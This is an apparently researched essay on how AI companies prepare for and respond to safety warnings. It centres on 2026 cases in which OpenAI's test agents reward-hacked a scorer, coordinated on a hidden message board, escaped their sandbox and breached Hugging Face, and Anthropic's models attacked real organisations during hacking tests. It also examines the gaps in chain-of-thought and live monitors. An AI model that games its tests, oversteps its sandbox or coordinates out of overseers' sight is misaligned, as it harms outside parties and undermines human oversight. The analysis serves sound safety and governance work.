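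Thiokol had nearly a veto, because Hardy would not launch against its advice. It gave up that veto when its managers overruled their engineers to accommodate what the Presidential Commission called "a major customer". Who can lift a stop therefore matters as much as who can impose one. An AI company might let an engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely pause a training run for 24 hours, and let only a manager who has no responsibility for the release date restart it sooner.

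After a near miss, a review should spell out what would have happened with slightly worse luck. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. But Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people tend to relax when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and are more willing to take precautions when they see it as one that almost happened. A reviewer could describe the same event as "the agent reached an outside server but did no damage" or as "the agent reached an outside server, and only an expired password stopped it."

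Reviews also depend on people reporting their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation that offers pilots some protection from penalties if they report an error promptly. An AI company could similarly promise not to punish an engineer for reporting a badly configured sandbox.

### Whether AI companies are repeating known mistakes

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating organisational errors that safety researchers identified long ago. One is treating a component's good scores as proof that the whole system is safe. The Chernobyl accident depended on how parts of the reactor interacted, and investigators did not find a specific component failure to blame. Similarly, an AI product can do harm even when its model passes its tests and its filter works as designed.

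Another error is to reject bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt its bonds, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues see similar attitudes in technology companies. They note that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", which is weak evidence, but they also cite testimony from a former employee, Frances Haugen, that Meta systematically ignored its researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

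Companies can also push responsibility onto people who have little control. In 2018 an automated Uber car failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. People lose concentration when they watch a mostly reliable machine, so a person whom a company relies on to catch an AI agent's errors may miss them and then be blamed for them.

One could object that AI companies, unlike airlines and nuclear plants, lack long experience with machines that change slowly. Thousands of flights by one type of aircraft reveal how it fails. A frontier AI company may replace its main model within months, and the new model may fail in different ways or have abilities that make an old safeguard useless. Past incidents would then be less useful for predicting future ones.

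Kroll and colleagues answer that software companies already manage complex, changing systems through site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Leaders agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have, and delay new features when a team exceeds it. They can usually override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review afterwards. This is a good precedent for settling conflicts between safety and schedules beforehand, but a weaker one for catastrophic risks. Outages are common, measurable and usually reversible, so companies can learn the right error budget by trial and error, which they can't do with catastrophes.

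There is too little stable operating experience with AI to trust precise accident rates, but the organisational lessons from other industries still apply. An engineer can send a warning to the right person, or refuse to run a system under untested conditions, without a reliable accident rate. The space shuttle also had little stable operating experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had treated the shuttle as operational when it was still experimental, so anomalies were routine and no longer stood out as warnings.

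## A worked case: how OpenAI and Anthropic had prepared for the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and it later found a fourth incident. Both companies have published accounts of what they knew and did beforehand, so outsiders can trace the earlier warnings, as investigators did with the shuttle's O-rings.

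All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and use a software flaw inside a sandbox. Many of the agents tried to cheat, which makes the breach a severe case of reward hacking.

### How OpenAI responded to its warnings

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives most of the dates. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet in ways OpenAI did not allow, and a team at the company noticed at about that time. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other. OpenAI describes no action in response.

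On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board and moving around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The agents became so active that an internal software service failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early the next day agents reached the internet again, and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems.

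Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating another internal alert from the day before.

| Period | Days | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 | A team noticed agents on the internet, and OpenAI describes no action that followed |
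| 27 June to 5 July | 8 | On-call staff traced an alert to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 to 7 July | 2 | Responders took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 to 11 July | 4 | Hacking tests ran again, and agents were back on the internet within about a day |
| 11 to 20 July | 9 | Agents attacked Hugging Face until 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to identify them |

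OpenAI noticed the problem about 46 days before the breach, but it spent only two of those days containing the agents. The date it noticed the problem is approximate.

The on-call staff had some excuse on 27 June. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, and the activity that triggered the alert was inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff receive, so outsiders can't tell how often stopping a test in response to one would have been unnecessary.

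However, stopping would have caused little delay. OpenAI's pause in early July held up its hacking tests for two days, whereas its pause in reinforcement learning after the breach lasted two weeks. Counting only those days, a two-day pause after every such alert would save as much time as it took if one alert in seven led to an incident like this one. Pausing would be worthwhile at an even lower rate, because stopping a test is less disruptive than stopping training and because the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. But a pause helps only if staff use it to find the underlying problem.

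OpenAI did not find it in July. Its responders treated the compromised service as a security flaw in one piece of software, and the agents soon found another flaw in the same software. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know then about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May". Some employees did, but apparently not the people who could have connected the warnings. Different parts of OpenAI held different pieces of the information, as American agencies did before September 2001.

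OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It is still reviewing how it handles such incidents in training and testing.

### Monitoring that covered other work

OpenAI already had a technique, chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have caught the agents in time. An automated system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had long used it, but mainly on the agents that help its employees write code, not on research workloads such as ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

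That claim is about a version of the monitor that OpenAI had revised and greatly expanded since the breach, so the version it was using in July might have done worse. OpenAI was also testing the monitor on an incident it already understood, and it gives no false-alarm rate. It has similar evidence for an existing tool in its coding product, Codex, that uses a second model to review risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent run that OpenAI checked.

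OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because they would have kept it from measuring how well the model could hack. But it could still have run a monitor that only watched for agents leaving the sandbox, since that wouldn't have affected the measurements.

OpenAI might also have had time to expand its monitoring before the breach. It identified its agents on 20 July and reported on 26 August that the expanded monitoring would have caught them. Those 37 days are fewer than the 46 between the first observation and the breach. OpenAI was responding to an emergency by then, and a team with one odd finding in May could hardly have got the same resources. Still, the work was quick enough that starting early could have made a difference.

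OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, 14 days before the breach, which was more warning than a page the day before would have given. The company also had no rule for what people should do with an alert.

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people it pages can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but OpenAI leaves the decision to staff. OpenAI is still working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

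This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Thiokol's managers failed to do that before the Challenger launch. On 27 June, responders had traced the alert to real agent activity, so they could not have dismissed it as false. If OpenAI classed the alert as severe, the new rule would have required them to pause the evaluation.

The alert of 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the new rule had applied, the tests would have been paused by 13:03, even if notifying staff and reaching a decision had each taken the full 30 minutes. The rule could have made a difference, but that depends largely on what counts as severe, and OpenAI was still writing the definitions in August.

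### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the non-profit METR to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice as they raised questions about the data. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

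METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation, so planning only for what one agent could do alone would have underestimated the danger.

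Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI later checked its results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or about 22 percent. These accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Looking for impossible tasks before giving agents so much time to work on them would have been one of the easiest precautions OpenAI could have taken.

METR's review is little help in judging OpenAI's decisions. It didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, or OpenAI's own investigation and plans for improvement. Nearly all of the transcripts came from 7 July or later. METR therefore couldn't establish why the observation in late May didn't lead to action, or what the on-call staff considered on 27 June. The only detailed account of those decisions comes from OpenAI.

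OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement while drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

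Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents, so readers can't check how clearly the agents were told what was off limits.

### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

In April, Anthropic had begun a much larger effort to prepare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos, the company's newest class of model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were also using autonomous agents on a scale that its older controls were not designed for.

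Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated into safeguards and security work from reinforcement learning and from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

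The exit criteria made it harder for managers to call engineers back as soon as a product fell behind. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were. The results it lists include giving fewer people and programs standing access to its models and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. OpenAI was tightening outbound access across its research clusters several months later, after the Hugging Face breach.

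In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring systems it uses to train models. It had been checking them for reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed only late in training that the model tended to cheat. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing the model game its rewards. By spring, its teams were producing environments faster than anyone could check them.

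The freeze lasted about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. The process was still flawed, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

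Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. The experiment is good evidence that training on flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much harm the April freeze prevented, because Anthropic concentrated the flawed environments on purpose.

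Anthropic moved 150 engineers in April, as Nolan correctly reports, but some press coverage gives the impression that it did so in response to the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* says the company "is reallocating" them, in an article about changes after the incidents. Moving them before a public embarrassment is much stronger evidence of preparation than moving them after one.

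However, the effort came before Anthropic discovered the incidents, not before all of them happened. The earliest known incident took place in January.

### The tests that Anthropic didn't watch

Anthropic writes that its spring effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had automated systems review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

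All four incidents occurred in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, and neither company realised. The models then attacked real organisations while trying to complete fictional exercises.

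Anthropic says either company might have prevented this by testing the connection before starting, watching the logs during the test or reading more of the transcripts afterwards. It also thinks clear instructions about which systems were out of bounds would probably have kept the models off the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even someone who checked once a day could have caught the longest ones.

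These checks are ordinary, yet the company didn't make them, even though it had just moved 150 engineers. One reason may be that, as Anthropic notes, a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Anthropic's security effort concentrated on protecting its own models, data and systems, and the tests ran on separate equipment with no access to any of those. A threat model that starts with the company's own assets can easily overlook harm to other people's computers.

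Anthropic learned of the problem only because OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July. On 23 July it began reviewing its own tests, found signs of internet access, and stopped all of its hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It did not notify Irregular and the affected organisations until Monday 27 July, although the victims could have used the weekend to change their passwords. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

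Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for the review had improved Anthropic's investigation before METR reported anything.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On 9 September it concluded that the models had misbehaved in two ways: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing (biased reasoning), and they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). Tendencies like these call for new training and new tests, in addition to fixing bad settings.

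Earlier system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, had described milder forms of both behaviours. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, and Mythos Preview had taken reckless actions, including searching for users' credentials. Anthropic's pre-release tests still did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

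### What the companies changed

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models that drove the attack, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. Since then it has tightened the isolation of its research systems and begun building a tool to stop all evaluations of a given type at once. It is also deciding who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, and setting levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene during training. Knowing all of this would have helped a responder on 27 June.

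Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It told Axios that the pauses in training gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Outside testers must now confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every hacking test, check that the task is possible, state what is out of bounds, and monitor the agent as it works.

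The companies made different choices about false alarms in their new monitors. Anthropic's monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. This stops a fast-moving agent sooner, but false alarms spoil more legitimate tests. OpenAI's monitor alerts people first and gives them half an hour to decide what to do. This keeps more tests running, but half an hour may be too long if an agent can do damage in one minute.

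Neither company has solved the problem in the models themselves. In Anthropic's simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour in its tests, but a newer monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

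Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that companies need predictable, verifiable rules for slowing down rather than ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Scoring the two companies

The scores below are judgements about the period before each company discovered its incidents, based mainly on what the companies have written about themselves.

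| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Yes. It had studied reward hacking for a decade | Mostly. Its system cards described milder forms of both behaviours, though not before the January incident |
| Given priority | Partly. Its chain-of-thought monitoring concentrated on coding agents | Partly. Security and training came before new products, but outside tests did not |
| Staffed | Partly. It had on-call responders, but nobody clearly owned misbehaviour by models | Mostly. It moved about 150 engineers, but the work did not extend to evaluations |
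| Tested | No. It wrote a test for attacks on outside infrastructure only afterwards | Partly. It checked its training environments but not its partner's internet connection |
| Threshold set | No. It had no clear rule for when an alert should stop a test | Partly. It had exit criteria for teams but no known rule for stopping an outside test |
| Warning acted on | Partly. It repaired a service in July, but let the tests continue in June and resumed them too soon | Yes. It stopped its tests on the day it found signs of trouble, though it had to learn where to look from OpenAI |

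Anthropic scores better than OpenAI at most steps in the table, but its incidents went unnoticed for longer. One from January went undetected for at least six months, until the company found it in August, compared with nine days for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did too little with the warnings it had. Few warnings could reach Anthropic because of the way it had set up its monitoring. The table also doesn't show the scale of the harm. Anthropic's incidents involved single agents in seven test runs, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

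Hindsight affects some of these scores more than others. OpenAI's staff recorded three clear warnings at the time: agents on the internet in late May, agents moving around the research network on 27 June, and agents in control of a shared service on 5 July. Staff could tell from these warnings that a hacking test had gone beyond its limits, even if they couldn't foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

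OpenAI's records contained other evidence, but the company reports it as a finding of its later investigation. On 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no connection with the July breach. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Managers can't have ignored this evidence, because nobody had shown it to them, but OpenAI can fairly be criticized for not arranging for anyone to look for it.

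Before July, almost nobody could have been expected to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack another company, which OpenAI calls the first known case of its kind. But the general danger of agents misbehaving was familiar. The Decoder reports that METR had recently documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies.

Anthropic's system cards are weaker evidence of foresight than they first appear. Mythos Preview was still in training in February, so no one could have used its system card to prepare for the January incident. The open internet connection is a fairer test of the company's preparation, because Anthropic could have checked it at any time without knowing anything about how its models would behave.

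### Reviews still to come

Officials may obtain more evidence about OpenAI's decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. European law may be less useful because, as The Next Web points out, the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never put on the market.

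Anthropic has given METR more freedom than OpenAI did. Anthropic and METR's first agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. It covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

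Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that this is enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and will inevitably leave some areas unexamined. METR could reduce that problem by first examining a few decisions, such as who approved Irregular's tests and what they checked. As of mid-October, METR does not appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's four incidents.

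## Judging an organisation's preparation from outside

Few outsiders get to work inside a frontier AI company, as six METR staff did at Anthropic. Regulators, board members, investors and journalists usually have to judge a company's preparation from its documents, other people's estimates and what employees will tell them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A published safety framework shows what a company has promised, and comparing versions shows which promises it has weakened, but neither shows whether anyone is doing the promised work. Risk reports and system cards describe particular models, so readers can check more of what they contain, but the company chooses the tests and writes up the results. The most credible passages are those that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's description of a model that made excuses for fixing prices.

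Staffing data can reveal a large gap or a sudden change, but a headcount doesn't show whether safety staff have computing chips or influence. The companies also dispute the only outside count.

Incident reports are better evidence of conduct because they contain dates. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, let outsiders trace what the company did after each warning. But a company writes such a report only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. A company that searches hard will also find more incidents, so incident counts are a poor measure of safety.

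An auditor can check claims that nobody should accept on the company's word, but only those within the scope of the audit. For example, an auditor who checks procedures may confirm that a committee met without asking whether its decision was sensible.

Employees can reveal what public documents don't record, such as the refused requests for compute that hampered OpenAI's Superalignment team. But each employee sees only part of the company, and those with grievances have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented colleagues do. Their testimony is strongest when several people separately describe the same event and a dated document supports them.

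### Two sets of grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines several of these kinds of evidence. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, using the American scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains.

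*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines only one kind of document, but in more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

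The two assessments have five frontier companies in common.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: overall score | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Stelling and colleagues: overall score (%) | Risk governance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B | 34 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | C | 33 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | C- | 20 | 12 |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | D+ | 21 | 15 |
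| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 16 | 16 |

Neither assessment gives any company a good mark. The column on existential safety is the most relevant to preparation, because it covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their worst grade in that column and their best for sharing information. A reader who looks only at the overall score could therefore mistake a company's openness about safety problems for progress in solving them.

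The percentages are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, which older industries took decades to reach. But most companies could promise much more without inventing anything, since a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18. The companies also share some gaps. For example, no framework scored above 10 percent for a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

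Stelling and colleagues also scored risk culture, the habits and attitudes that affect how staff deal with danger. They split it into the tone set by leaders, everyday awareness of risk, and whether people can speak up. NVIDIA did best on everyday awareness, with 75 percent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs, while eight of the 12 companies got 10 percent or less. On speaking up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90 percent, partly for promising anonymous reporting channels, and OpenAI got 25 percent.

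### Good documents and bad conduct

xAI's marks are a reason for caution. Its framework earned 50 percent each for tone and everyday awareness and 75 percent for speaking up, which puts it among the better companies on culture. Part of the awareness mark came from xAI saying that it might survey its employees. Yet the experts on the other panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

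Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and checked whether it described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could therefore score well for setting a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model, or score badly while doing careful work that it hasn't written down. Public grades may make this worse, since they give companies a reason to write promises that will earn marks.

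The Future of Life Institute considered more kinds of evidence, including lawsuits and press investigations, but it couldn't verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were true. It acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. The experts could weight the indicators in a domain as they liked. A few indicators have little to do with preparation, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

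OpenAI led the index's risk assessment domain, largely because it tested for more dangers and worked with a variety of outside testers. The index came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's first internal warning came before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but nobody outside the company could have known about it. The institute had still identified a closely related weakness. OpenAI had disclosed in the survey that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute urged it to assess such use beforehand, a recommendation that would have been more informative to an investor than the C+ next to it.

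Both assessments also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues rated the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its promise to pause, which the company has since dropped. Potential conflicts of interest also matter. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

### What the law lets outsiders demand

European regulators can ask about some of what these assessments miss. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is optional, and companies may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's duties for these models on 2 August 2026.

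Companies that sign the Code commit to clear responsibility for serious risks at every level. One way to do this is to have a board committee oversee the work and make the heads of research or products answer for the risks they create. An executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors those risks, and an internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the system works. The manager who wants to launch a product is then no longer the only senior person judging its risks.

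The Code also commits the company's leadership to overseeing how much staff, money, information and compute these people get. This addresses what went wrong with Superalignment more directly than any published framework does. But the Code requires only "appropriate" resources, which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A regulator who thought 4 percent of compute was too little would have to argue that without a figure in the Code to cite.

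Signatories to the Code promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists possible signs of one. Some are easy to check, such as an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, or reporting channels that people use and managers act on. A company can easily fake others, such as leaders setting the right tone.

If a model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to report it to the EU's AI Office, which can also request records of important safety decisions. But the five days start only when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August, so a deadline like this wouldn't have required a report for months. A company with weak monitoring will report late without breaking the rule. The AI Office also receives full reports on each model, while journalists and the public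 get only summaries.

California's SB 53 gives the public more information by requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of using models internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines therefore give companies some reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to word them vaguely.

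Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before to hire an independent outside auditor annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spent about $3 million on compute and infrastructure every hour and a half in the first half of 2026, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the fines do.

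SB 315 also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These summaries could cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

According to a summary of the law by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Carahsoft describes the audit as a check on whether the company complies with its own framework. If so, the quality of the audit depends on the quality of the framework. An auditor can easily check whether a company tested its models every three months, but can hardly check whether it kept a promise to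 consider further measures where appropriate.

Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The first audit duty starts almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026 holds, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete will grow about fourteenfold in that period.

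### Voluntary steps in the meantime

Some companies have promised outsiders access sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had begun doing so with METR by mid-October. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, which is a stronger term than any in the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated. None of those frameworks promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

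Outsiders can judge OpenAI's pledge on the same terms by asking how many evaluators it has admitted, which records they can see and who approves their reports. Its six-day arrangement with METR after the Hugging Face breach would not meet those terms.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It overlaps with the Illinois law but is voluntary and has no penalties. It could bring in auditors before 2028, and outsiders can judge it by whether each company names its auditor and publishes what the auditor may examine. Embedded evaluators can probably learn more than an annual compliance auditor, because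 they can follow a decision as people make it. But a company that admits them voluntarily can remove them, perhaps just when they have found something serious.

### Deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and examine governance records and compute allocation. They could therefore check whether whoever is responsible for a problem had received any compute, which a reader of the company's framework can't do.

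The proposal includes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation more broadly. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. Under the proposal, an audit's findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a new release or a serious incident.

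The main objection to audits is that they may become a formality. Companies usually pay their own auditors, and few people have the necessary skills. A superficial audit could do harm if a board treated it as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help with independence but would do less about the shortage of auditors, which a rapid increase in demand would make worse. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from that demand.

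### Compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* begins its case for compulsory insurance with the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected damage is $500 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $300 million a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

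If the law requires full cover, an insurer that understands the danger charges at least $500 million a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so the company saves money by building the safeguard. The insurer can also set conditions, monitor the company and pay for safety research. The article recommends limiting the requirement to catastrophic risks and encouraging a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the AI companies own jointly. It also recommends barring companies from insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

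The scheme fails if the insurer can't judge the risk. If it charged $500 million with or without the safeguard, building one would save the company nothing. The company would have even less reason to build it than before, because the insurer would also cover the $100 million expected loss that the company used to bear itself. Critics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers in other fields have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking. This objection is serious because catastrophes caused by AI have no long record of claims from which to set a price. A single insurer would have less reason to cut prices to win customers, but it would still need something like the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The article's author works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research.

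### Ten questions to ask

Outsiders can ask better questions now, without new laws. A board member can insist on answers to all the questions below, and an investor can make those answers a condition of investing. The AI Office can request some of the records from companies that have signed the Code. A journalist can at least report which questions a company declined to answer, though a refusal is weaker evidence than a bad answer because some details really are confidential.

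The questions work best about one named problem, such as agents that escape from a test environment.

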